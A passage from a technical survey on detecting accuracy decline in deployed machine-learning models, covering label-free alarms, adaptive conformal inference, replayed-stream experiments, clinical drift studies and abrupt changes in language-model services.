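For a moderation classifier, a high error is a mistake. Suppose the monitor flagged 10% of posts before release, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. The assumption limits wrong flags to 2% of posts, so if the monitor now flags 25%, at least 23% must be mistakes. But a football tournament might bring in many aggressive-sounding posts that the classifier handles correctly. If these posts account for the extra flags, the assumption is false and the alarm may be false too.

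Amoukou and colleagues don't claim the assumption always holds exactly. They argue that a large violation would require a shift specifically toward the rare inputs that look difficult but aren't. The tournament shows how an ordinary change in topic could cause such a shift.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* also describes a weaker assumption from later work by Schirmer and colleagues. It allows wrong flags to become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of mistakes that the monitor fails to flag. The share of flagged posts, minus the original share of wrong flags, is then still no larger than the share of mistakes. In the example, if the monitor flags 25% of posts, the classifier must still be wrong on at least 23%. Checking either assumption requires the labels that the method is meant to avoid needing.

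Neither assumption guarantees that the monitor will detect a fall in accuracy. If the platform rewrites its policy but users post as before, the share of flagged posts stays the same and the monitor raises no alarm.

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) compares the classifier with alternatives that fit its training data about equally well. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) generate these alternatives by giving the classifier a final layer with random variation.

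1. Before release, it draws many batches from held-out data. For each batch, it samples several alternatives and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the classifier.
2. After release, it repeats this calculation on an unlabelled batch of the same size, with the same number of alternatives.
3. It raises an alarm if the new rate is at or above the level that only a share α of the original batches reached.

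The idea is that the training data allow little disagreement about familiar posts and more about unfamiliar ones. This approach replaces the drift bound with the assumption that any fall in accuracy comes from covariate shift. A policy change violates this assumption, and the alternatives continue to agree with the classifier because they have learned the old policy too.

The false-alarm rate α also applies to one batch at a time. With α = 0.05 and one batch a day, the platform should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

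### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) is a way to adjust prediction sets, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of data. On the moderation platform, posts whose set contains both "ban" and "no ban" could go to a moderator. A setting ψ controls how readily the model returns larger sets.

Timans and colleagues give the update rule, in a generalised form due to Feldman and colleagues, as

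ψ_{t+1} = ψ_t + γ(z_t − ε),

where z_t is now 1 if the set missed the correct answer, ε is the miss rate that the user will tolerate, and γ is the step size. A miss makes the next sets larger, and a hit makes them slightly smaller.

Adding up the updates over T steps shows why the long-run miss rate approaches ε:

(1/T) Σ z_t − ε = (ψ_{T+1} − ψ_1)/(γT).

Suppose the set contains every answer when ψ is at least 1 and none when ψ is at most 0. Then ψ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because a full set never misses and an empty one always does. The average miss rate over T steps is therefore within (1 + γ)/(γT) of ε. This bound is deterministic, and with γ = 0.01 it is about one percentage point after 10,000 steps.

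The same sum applies to any stretch of the deployment, so the method can't miss too often for long. Over any 1,000 consecutive steps, the miss rate is within about ten percentage points of ε, but over 100 steps the bound does not rule out every set missing.

This guarantee is still only about averages, so a useless method can meet it too. With ε = 0.1, a model could return both answers on nine posts and an empty set on the tenth, and repeat this forever. Its long-run miss rate would be exactly 10% on any data, but its sets would give no information about the correct answer for any post.

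The update also needs the correct answer at every step, and it meets its target by changing the sets. If the classifier gets worse, the miss rate can stay near 10% while more and more posts go to moderators, so a platform using this method should also watch how many posts receive both answers. Timans and colleagues point out that ψ accumulates the same differences, z_t − ε, as an additive version of their betting test. The test uses the total to decide when to raise an alarm, whereas adaptive conformal inference uses it to change the sets.

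### Choosing between the guarantees

A platform can use one random sample of labels to compute a running average, run an alarm and estimate current accuracy. Only the estimate of current accuracy needs the drift bound, so the other two remain valid if the bound is wrong.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Labels after release | Assumption | What it does not promise about accuracy now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
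| Random-sample average | Average accuracy since launch | A random share Q | Purchases unrelated to the outcomes | Accuracy may have collapsed recently |
| Confidence-sequence alarm | False alarms about the average error rate | Every step, possibly late | Independent draws | A long good record can hide a fall |
| Betting test | False alarms about the error rate at any step | Every step, or a share chosen before seeing the posts | None on the shift; one lasting change for the speed result | No alarm doesn't mean accuracy is above the threshold |
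| Prediction-powered monitoring | False alarms about the average error rate | At least one per step | Independent data; labelled and unlabelled posts from the same distribution at each step | A long good record can hide a fall |
| Error-predictor alarm | False alarms about the average share of high errors | None | Wrong flags no more common than before release | A change in the correct answers can go unnoticed |
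| D3M | False alarms per batch while the data stay the same | None | Any fall in accuracy comes from covariate shift | A change in the correct answers can go unnoticed |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Long-run miss rate of the prediction sets | Every step | None on the data; larger sets must miss less often | The classifier may be getting worse while its sets grow |

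## Experiments on recorded and simulated data streams

Most of the guarantees above concern the worst stream that the assumptions allow, while experiments measure how monitors perform on particular streams. Researchers take a data set in which every answer is known, play it back in order, and hide each answer until the monitor requests it.

### The three MLDemon streams

In 2022, Ginart and colleagues compared periodic querying, Request-and-Reverify and MLDemon on three streams. The first is a real email inbox from the early 2000s, in date order, in which a classifier detects spam. The second is a set of Australian weather records, from which a classifier predicts rain. For both, they trained a simple model (logistic regression) on the first 5% of the data and used the rest to simulate deployment.

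The third stream is partly simulated, because the researchers used real photos but chose their order. A face-recognition network has to identify which of 400 people each photo shows, and the share of people wearing masks rises as if a pandemic had begun.

All three monitors bought labels in batches of 35. The errors in the table are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| | Spam | Weather | Faces |
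| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 7,300 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| Accuracy at launch | 92% | 86% | 38% |
| Error with no labels | 13.4 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| Error with every label, averaging the last 35 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Stricter target for the error | 7.7 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Periodic query rate at the stricter target | 7.1% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| Looser target for the error | 8.7 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Periodic query rate at the looser target | 6.3% | 4.1% | 0.5% |

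The target errors lie 15% and 30% of the way from the error with every label to the error with no labels. They are much lower than the theory guarantees. As noted earlier, batches of 35 guarantee a tolerance of only about 44 points, four to seven times the errors periodic querying achieved here.

Ginart and colleagues made eight versions of each stream by shuffling the items within blocks of 32. They also varied which stretch of the weather data they used and when the masks appeared. But the eight versions of the spam stream contain the same inbox's emails in slightly different orders, so the error bars give little information about how the monitors would do on someone else's email.

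### Measuring error without knowing the true accuracy

A recorded stream has only one item per step, so the true accuracy µ_t is unknown even when every answer is available. Ginart and colleagues instead use the classifier's average accuracy over the last 250 items. At 92% accuracy, this average has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough for comparing monitors.

The larger problem is that a moving average lags behind sudden changes, so scoring against it penalises monitors that react quickly. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and a monitor immediately buys 35 labels. It will correctly estimate accuracy at about 0.60, but the moving average will still be about 0.86, so the estimate would be scored as wrong by 26 percentage points.

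The weather stream also probably violates at least one of two assumptions in the analysis of periodic querying, independent draws and slow drift. If accuracy were steady and each prediction's success independent of the others, the average of the last 35 labels would differ from the average of the last 250 by about 4 points at 86% accuracy, and by at most about 6 points at any accuracy. The reported difference is 9.1 points. Either the classifier's mistakes came in clusters, as they might during unusual weather, or its accuracy changed a lot within a few hundred steps.

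Simulated streams avoid the problem of measuring µ_t, but only because experimenters can draw from each step's distribution as often as they like. In their tests of the betting alarm, Timans and colleagues estimate the true error rate at each step from a large separate sample, for example 1,000 draws from that step's distribution. At an error rate of 10%, this estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point and no lag.

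### Whether watching the inputs saves labels

At equal measured error, MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than periodic querying and, in some cases, about a third fewer than Request-and-Reverify. Comparing at equal error matters because, as the section on unlabelled inputs explained, most of MLDemon's theoretical reduction in labels comes from waiting longer between batches, which a periodic schedule can also do. Ginart and colleagues tried a range of query rates for each method, so MLDemon couldn't gain an advantage just by waiting longer. Any real reduction must come from using the inputs to better time when it requests labels.

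MLDemon saved no queries on the weather stream. It uses a regression to predict changes in accuracy from changes in the inputs, and the standard error of this forecast was 17.5 points on that stream. Accuracy differed from its launch value by only 13.4 points on average, so MLDemon ignored the inputs and behaved like periodic querying. The forecast error was 7.0 points for spam and 3.0 for faces. On the spam stream, MLDemon saved a few queries at the stricter target and more at the looser one.

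Request-and-Reverify's results were less consistent. On the weather stream, it performed about as well as periodic querying at the stricter target but poorly at the looser one. On the face stream, it benefited from the network's internal representation of each photo, which makes masks easy to detect. But it missed a gradual decline in accuracy early in the stream and requested labels only near the end, when mask-wearing rose sharply. MLDemon caught the decline through its scheduled batches. Missing the decline is a mild version of the failure in the proof against Request-and-Reverify, where accuracy changes but the detector's signal doesn't.

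However, it is unclear what the face stream contained. According to the paper's main text, mask-wearing grew slowly and then rose sharply. The appendix instead describes a share of masked faces that stayed at 10% until it jumped to 99% at a random time, so there would be no slow decline in accuracy to miss.

Inputs can reveal little about a change in accuracy, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a model with an error rate of 17% is deployed in two new regions, and the inputs shift by the same amount in both. The error rate falls to 15% in one region and rises to 28% in the other. MLDemon's regression predicts only the size of a change, not its direction, but the sizes also differ, at 2 and 11 points. A regression on the size of the input shift would predict the same change for both regions and be wrong by at least 4.5 points for one of them.

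All of MLDemon's experiments concern the estimation problem. The theory predicts much larger savings in the decision problem, where a monitor can wait longer while accuracy is far from the warning threshold, but these experiments don't test that prediction.

### A rough check on staleness

The published query rates can be used to check one part of the theory. With a fixed batch size, only staleness depends on the schedule, and the bound on average staleness is proportional to cycle length. If actual staleness is also proportional to cycle length, a platform that accepts twice as much staleness can use cycles twice as long and buy half as many labels.

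Compared with using every label, the looser target allows twice as much additional error as the stricter one. Switching to the looser target reduced the number of labels used by 45% on the weather stream, 62% on the face stream and 11% on the spam stream.

The weather result is close to the predicted 50%, but the spam result is far from it. At these rates a run on the spam stream contains only 13 to 15 batches, so the error may depend heavily on whether one of them falls just after a change. Two targets per stream are also too few to establish a relationship. The theory gives an upper limit on staleness, so a stream on which accuracy moves back and forth could behave differently without contradicting it.

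### Fixed and adaptive windows

The adaptive-window method of Han and colleagues sets how many old labels to use by comparing averages over different periods. Their experiments use it to choose between models rather than to estimate one model's accuracy, but one task is very similar to monitoring. The task is to estimate what share of new machine-learning preprints concern deep learning, and they count a preprint if its abstract contains words such as "deep" or "neural". The data cover 118,883 papers over 200 weeks from March 2020.

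Each week provides 15 papers for making estimates and five for choosing between them. The five candidate estimates are the averages over the last 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 weeks, or over all weeks so far if there are fewer. The remaining papers, usually 300 to 1,200 a week, show how good the chosen estimate was. They are a better check than a moving average because they come from the same week as the estimate.

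The second task is to predict apartment prices in Dubai, using 211,432 sales over 192 months. Each month, the method chooses one of ten models, each of which pairs one of two learning algorithms with one of five lengths of training history. The table compares this method with choosing the model using a fixed window of validation data. The figures for the preprints are mean squared errors in excess of the best possible, and those for the apartments are mean squared errors on the logarithm of the price.

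| Validation window | Preprint topics (× 10⁻³) | Apartment prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

As the theory predicts, long windows worked best for the slowly drifting preprint topics and short ones for apartment prices, which changed more abruptly. The adaptive method did fairly well on both with no advance information about the kind of drift. On the preprints, its typical error was about 4.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the best fixed window and 8.2 for the worst.

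But a fixed window of 16 periods did as well as the adaptive method on both tasks, to the precision reported. The real data therefore don't show that adapting is better than choosing a medium-length window. The adaptive method's advantage is that nobody has to guess a suitable window length for a new stream, and 16 periods meant four months for the preprints and sixteen months for the apartments.

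The evidence for adapting is stronger on simulated data. Han and colleagues generated 100 periods of data in which an average moved up and down, with only two to four validation samples per period. When the noise was low, the adaptive method beat all five fixed windows. When they raised the noise variance tenfold, long windows became more competitive. This also fits the theory. If a single observation has standard deviation σ, balancing noise of σ/√r against staleness of order rΔ gives a best window r of order (σ/Δ)^(2/3), so ten times the variance makes the best window about 2.2 times as long.

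The theorem doesn't cover the settings used in these experiments, because they leave out part of the noise allowance. Leaving it out lets the method detect changes sooner, and the good results suggest that the full allowance is larger than needed on such data.

### False alarms on shifting streams

Timans and colleagues compared their betting test with a simpler alarm that goes off when the observed average error rate exceeds the limit. The limit was 10%, and the betting test was allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm. They ran each experiment 50 times on three kinds of data:

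- **Photos with outliers:** a model has to flag images that don't belong to its training data. The stream starts with ordinary photos of objects, and every 200 steps the share of house-number images rises by five percentage points.
- **Satellite images:** a model trained on 11 years of images classifies buildings and land use in the following five years. Each year supplies 365 steps, to imitate one image a day.
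- **Ship turbines:** a model trained on a healthy gas turbine predicts the condition of its compressor, which gradually wears out over about 12,000 recordings.

The results were similar on all three. The simple average followed the true error rate closely but often raised an alarm too early. The betting test kept false alarms within its limit but took longer to detect real violations. It was still faster than the other two tests that control false alarms, one of which adds up evidence instead of multiplying it.

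The simple average fails because it raises false alarms too often. In two of the experiments, the monitors used only the last 50 labels, and six mistakes were enough for an alarm. A model with a true error rate of 5%, well within the limit, makes six or more mistakes on 50 labels about 3.8% of the time. Over 1,500 steps there are 30 separate windows of this length, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 69%, and higher if the monitor checks after every label.

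Timans and colleagues tested the running average without an allowance for noise, so this result doesn't count against the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which includes one before raising an alarm. On the turbine data, the difference in delay between the simple average and the betting test was fairly small in most realistic settings, so protecting against false alarms didn't add much delay there.

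The satellite images also show why it isn't safe to assume that accuracy will fall steadily. The model's prediction sets missed the correct answer slightly less often in the second test year than in the first, and then much more often. A platform that judged the model to be holding its accuracy at the end of the second year would soon have been wrong.

In these experiments the monitor receives the correct label at every step, so they test the false-alarm guarantee and detection speed, but not how the method would perform if labels were expensive.

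### How much a second model helps

Labels are scarcer in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step the monitor receives one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones, so about 6% of the data has true labels. The monitor supplements these with artificial labels from a second model.

In the image experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to the pictures that a classifier received. The classifier's average error rate since launch passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at around step 760, and the method that used only the true labels raised one at step 800, so the second model cut the delay from 200 steps to about 160. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

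The deployed model can also be used as the second model. In a version of the experiment that scored the classifier's confidence instead of just whether its answers were right, this made the alarm go off earlier, at step 760 instead of about step 790.

The language-model experiment used the small model Qwen2-VL-2B to answer questions from five benchmarks on subjects including medicine and common sense. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that a larger model from a related series had answered incorrectly. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 530 with only true labels and at around step 500 with a second model.

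The benefit depended on the quality of the second model. With the weakest one tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a fixed reliance on its labels (η = 1), the average alarm came at step 528, almost no improvement. Adjusting η during the run brought the average alarm forward to step 509. With the strongest, GPT-4.1, the average alarm came at step 461 with η fixed and step 450 with η adjusted. The best combination reduced the delay after step 280 by about a third. This agrees with the theory, since a better second model reduces the noise more.

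The choice of hard questions may have affected this comparison. One Qwen model got all of these questions wrong, so other Qwen models may have got many of them wrong too. Those other models might have been more useful as second models on questions chosen in another way.

False alarms stayed below their target in the runs without a harmful change. But the main experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, including a probability δ_T of 20% for the data after release. In the paper's approximate formula, the delay is proportional to log(1/δ_T), so reducing δ_T from 20% to 4% would double the delay.

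The streams were also short, which helps any alarm based on the average since launch. In the language-model experiment, this average took 80 steps to pass the permitted level after 200 good steps. If the error rate rose all at once, the average would have taken 800 steps to pass that level after the same rise following 2,000 good steps, plus the time needed to be confident that it had. On a platform with years of good results, this delay, described in the section on alarms, would be far longer than the 30 to 80 steps gained from a second model.

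### How to test the Δ^(1/4) rate

The central result on bounded drift is that the best achievable combined loss grows as Δ^(1/4). Ginart and colleagues don't vary the speed of drift in their experiments, so their results can't test this rate. The other experiments measure alarm times or the quality of model selection, which the rate doesn't describe.

The recorded streams are also far shorter than the deployments the theory is about. On the spam stream, accuracy was on average 13.4 points away from its launch value, so over the 7,300 steps it must have moved by an average of at least about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per step. That is more than 180 times the drift in the running example, Δ = 10⁻⁷. At that drift, a change of 13.4 points takes at least 1.34 million steps.

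A direct test would be easy to simulate, because the coin-toss streams from the lower-bound proof are just random outcomes with a slowly changing probability and require no real posts or classifier. One could run periodic querying with c = 0.1 on such streams at Δ = 10⁻⁷ and Δ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, choosing the best batch size and wait for each. The theory predicts that the loss will be twice as large at the faster drift. With the schedules described earlier, the limits are about 0.021 and 0.042. The simulation would test whether the rate and its constants describe actual losses on hard streams, but only the proof can show that no better monitor exists.

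Recorded data could show whether ordinary streams behave this way. Keeping only every sixteenth item of the weather stream would leave about 2,800 steps with roughly the same overall change in accuracy, so accuracy would drift up to 16 times faster per step. If accuracy moved steadily in one direction, the best combined loss should double. If it moved like a random walk, it would typically change only four times as much per step. The schedule for random drift needs labels at a rate of order Δ²/ε⁴, which gives a combined loss of order Δ^(2/5), so the loss should rise by a factor of about 1.7. Eight shuffled copies of one stream would not be enough to distinguish 1.7 from 2, which would take many independent streams.

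## How fast accuracy changes in deployed systems

Ginart and colleagues defend the drift bound by arguing that many real drifts take days or weeks. Hospital records support this and suggest that gradual drift often takes even longer, from months to years. But records from language-model services show that a routine software change can affect a large share of answers within two days, which is too abrupt for any useful per-step bound to cover.

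### Gradual decline in clinical models

Hospitals are a good source of evidence on how fast accuracy changes because they usually learn what happened to each patient. Most clinical studies report AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A point here means a change of 0.01.

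Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time.

| System | AUROC before release | First six months | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
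| D: adverse outcomes, predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) covered a longer period in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, but they replayed past records rather than observing live use. Their model predicts whether a child arriving at Perth Children's Hospital will need a bed. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024.

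The next table shows three of these declines as daily speeds, and those speeds divided by traffic. The calculation uses AUROC in place of accuracy, with traffic and the rate of decline held constant. Each interval runs from the middle of one measurement period to the middle of another. For Systems A and D, the first period is the first six months of use.

| System | Predictions per day | Fall | Interval | Points per day | Drift per prediction |
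| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perth children's admissions | 187 | 5.3 points | 4.5 years | 0.003 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| System A | 1,700–2,300 | 3 points | 9–12 months | 0.008–0.011 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| System D | 93–124 | 4 points | 9–12 months | 0.011–0.015 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Systems A and D declined at similar speeds per day, but D's drift per prediction was about 24 times as fast because it made far fewer predictions per day. The running example, Δ = 10⁻⁷, is close to the last column's figures for Perth and System A. But on a platform with 1,000 posts an hour, it amounts to 0.24 points a day, at least 16 times as fast as any daily rate in the table.

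Monitoring drift this slow takes few labels. The schedule with batches of 400 labels and a tolerance of 0.05 allows accuracy to move by 2.5 points between batches. At these speeds, accuracy takes from just under six months (System D) to just over two years (Perth) to move that far.

These speeds are rough estimates. Sampling error alone means System A's true fall could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The decline in Perth also wasn't steady. The patients changed most from January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave, and if the whole fall came after that, it was twice as fast as the table shows. A version of the model retrained every week still lost 1.3 points, so part of the fall may have happened because later patients were harder to predict, not because the model was outdated.

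Some models lose accuracy even more slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested ten models, each trained on data from a single earlier year, on Hong Kong patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, only 0.026 lower than the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data performed best.

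Vela and colleagues (2022) found more variety in an older and broader experiment, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four types of model with 32 datasets, and performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some errors grew gradually and sometimes shrank again, while others grew explosively, even where the data themselves grew only moderately and predictably. This is consistent with the theorem that accuracy can't change faster than the distribution, because a small movement in the data can produce a large total variation distance. For example, if every value rises slightly above the previous maximum, the distance is 1.

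### How the choice of measure affects the result

In a second study from Perth, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a general hospital's records from 2016 and 2017 and measured its accuracy in each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Accuracy averaged 83.0% over those quarters, higher than the 81.4% on the original data, but the model's probabilities became less reliable. The average gap between predicted and observed admission rates rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the daily forecast of beds needed, nearly exact at first, was off by 7.4 beds on average.

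A monitor that tracked only µ_t would therefore not have detected that the model had become much worse at its intended task. At the children's hospital, the daily bed error nearly quadrupled while AUROC fell by 5.3 points. Kopanitsa also found that calibration worsened before AUROC did.

AUROC can also fail to reflect changes in accuracy, because it doesn't depend on how common the outcome is and so stays the same under pure label shift. Other measures, such as the area under the precision–recall curve, depend heavily on class frequencies, and this area usually drops when positive cases become rarer. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that it fell from 0.881 over the first month to 0.777 over a full year. The share of denied claims had fallen from 45% to 33%, and AUROC fell by only 3.5 points.

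At the children's hospital, the inputs also changed much more than performance did. Williams and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 2022–2024 patients from those in the original training year, and it reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. If that result holds on new patients, the total variation distance between the two groups is at least 0.60. The admission model's AUROC fell by less than a tenth of that distance, so a Δ based on the inputs would have been more than ten times too high.

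### Abrupt changes

Accuracy can also change because someone alters the system around the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the software fails to match users with their activity records, it may record active users as having no activity. The researchers simulated this fault for half of the users in a public dataset, and the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by 0.09 on average. In live use, the score would change with the first faulty batch of data.

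A drift bound can't give a useful guarantee for such a jump. If accuracy falls by nine points in one step, Δ has to be at least 0.09. With a Δ that large, even a monitor that receives every label can guarantee only that its error is at most about 40 points. A smaller Δ would give a stronger guarantee, but the jump would violate the assumption behind it. A new record system or a rewritten moderation policy could cause the same problem, although none of the works cited here measures accuracy before and after such a change.

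In August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, went to servers configured for much longer inputs, and users received worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. If other answers stayed the same, this increase lowered accuracy by at most about 15 percentage points, and probably by less, since not every misrouted request would have produced a wrong answer.

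Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. The company says they were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so the errors were concentrated on certain users and labels from one conversation would not have been independent.

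A similar case followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming assistant to three product changes and reported that the company had resolved all three by April 20. One change, a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, lasted from March 4 to April 7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality from a changed prompt.

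These cases also violate the theory's assumption that the model f stays fixed. The theory needs a fixed f because it limits how fast accuracy changes by limiting how fast the data change. When a provider changes the model or its instructions, accuracy can jump even if users send the same requests.

### How often language-model services change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such changes happen. They monitored 189 endpoints, each an address at which a provider serves a particular model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). They compared the average probabilities over consecutive 24-hour windows and flagged only large, unusual differences.

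Over a combined 42.8 years of observation, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. No provider confirmed the details of a change. The 0.86 figure isn't an estimate of how often accuracy falls, because the method detects changes in a model's output but doesn't measure whether the answers got better or worse. In at least one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed.

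Users often can't find out when a model changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since introducing it in May 2024. None of the nine publishes enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in use is the one that was evaluated for safety.

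### Attackers

An attacker can deliberately cause a sudden drop in accuracy. A spammer may try different wordings until one gets past the filter and then send it in bulk. Suppose such a campaign suddenly makes up 10% of a platform's posts and the classifier misses all of it. If accuracy on other posts stays at 90%, overall accuracy falls to 81%.

An attacker who knows the monitoring schedule can also start an attack just after a batch of labels. This makes the worst case for a fixed schedule likely, and the 400-label monitor then misses the drop for more than ten days. If posts are instead checked at random at the same query rate, the attacker can't choose a safe time to start.

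Naveed and colleagues list malicious inputs among the causes of failure in deployed models, but none of the studies cited here tracks the accuracy of a spam or fraud model during an attack. The closest documented cases involve changes to a system's instructions rather than its inputs. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with altered instructions. Chauvin and colleagues report that the company blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

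### What a fixed schedule loses

Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 0.01 points a day, as in the hospital studies, and also drops by nine points once a year. Averaged over the year, the annual drop adds 0.025 points a day, which is most of the total drift. Periodic querying can control its average error with only a limit on average drift, so 400 labels every 71 days would keep that error within five points.

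However, a drop just after a batch would go unnoticed for 71 days. For a system like this, the platform should base the wait between batches on how long it can tolerate an unnoticed failure. If accuracy only drifted gradually, the platform could wait most of a year.

A fixed schedule can also miss a temporary problem. Anthropic released its fix for the misrouted requests six days after the traffic change. A monitor that buys one batch every 10.4 days has a 42% chance of buying none during a six-day problem.

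Detecting smaller drops requires more labels as well as better timing. At 90% accuracy, the difference in measured accuracy between two batches of 400 labels has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a nine-point drop would stand out, but a three-point drop could easily be chance.

Many abrupt changes have a known date, so a platform can buy an extra batch of labels after each software release or policy change. For models it rents from others, it can run a cheap test for unannounced changes and buy labels when the test detects one. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks with their method at $0.14 a year per model, using GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a short algebra test.

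### Labels that arrive late or never

The monitoring game assumes that an expert answers immediately, but in many systems the answer can't be known for days, weeks or even months. In Kopanitsa's study, labels typically took 1 to 3 days for System A, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 1 to 4 weeks for System D and 2 to 8 weeks for diagnoses. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and may learn of a loan default only months after granting the loan.

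Label delay matters little while drift is gradual. At System D's fastest estimated speed, AUROC falls by less than half a point in 30 days. Delay matters much more after a jump. The diagnostic model makes about 130 to 175 predictions a day, so if labels take eight weeks, it will make between 7,000 and 10,000 predictions after the jump before any of them can be checked.

Late labels can also bias an estimate. If a model predicts adverse events within 30 days, an event on day 7 produces a label that day, but the hospital must wait until day 30 to confirm that a patient had no event. A monitor that uses every label as soon as it arrives will overestimate the adverse event rate among recent patients, so it should include only patients whose 30 days have passed.

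Leest and colleagues try to estimate a model's current performance before the labels arrive. Their approach, online model testing, applies the change seen in recent data to older data with known labels, then measures the model's performance on the result. This is difficult because different causes can produce the same change. For example, recorded activity could fall because users are losing interest and becoming more likely to leave, or only because the records are incomplete.

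The table shows what happens when a method assumes the wrong cause. The first method gives more weight to older users who resemble the current ones. The second matches current users with older ones and assumes that the change affected only the records, so the labels still apply. All figures are averages over 30 simulations.

| What changed | Actual change in F1 | Error if the method assumes that users changed | Error if the method assumes that records changed |
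| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the activity records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, both methods did worse than reporting the old score. When both changes happened together, neither method was reliable. Leest and colleagues therefore use logs from the data pipeline to identify faults, reproduce them on the older data, and adjust separately for changes in the users. In their experiments with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates. But the approach requires the logs to record the fault, and it can't detect a change in the correct answer for the same user.

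Kopanitsa's results also suggest that such logs can give early warning. Missing inputs and late data were much more strongly associated with worsening calibration than patient demographics were, and they often changed first. The data came from four systems in one organisation, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### Why past speed doesn't limit future drift

Observation can show the average speed of drift and how often jumps occurred in the systems observed. The average speed between two dates is only a lower limit on the fastest drift between them. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports a test AUROC of 0.924 on data from 2020 to 2023 and 0.586 on data from 2024. These two figures can't show whether the fall took a day or a year, and with only 60 cases from 2024, even its size is uncertain.

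Averaging can also make a jump look gradual. Kopanitsa describes the decline of all four systems as gradual, but used monthly estimates and rolling windows, which spread a sudden change over weeks. The study also excluded systems whose owners frequently retrained them or changed their thresholds, so it provides no evidence about jumps caused by such changes.

A record with no jumps doesn't rule them out either. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observing OpenAI's endpoints. If changes occur independently at a constant rate, that record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with one change every 2.3 years on average. It also gives no information about how large the next change would be.

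Some changes never appear in the labels. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, so it can't measure a fall in accuracy among them. On a hospital ward, staff may respond to a correct warning and prevent the deterioration it predicted, so the warning is recorded as a mistake. If staff start responding more effectively, the model's measured accuracy can fall even though its warnings are as good as before.
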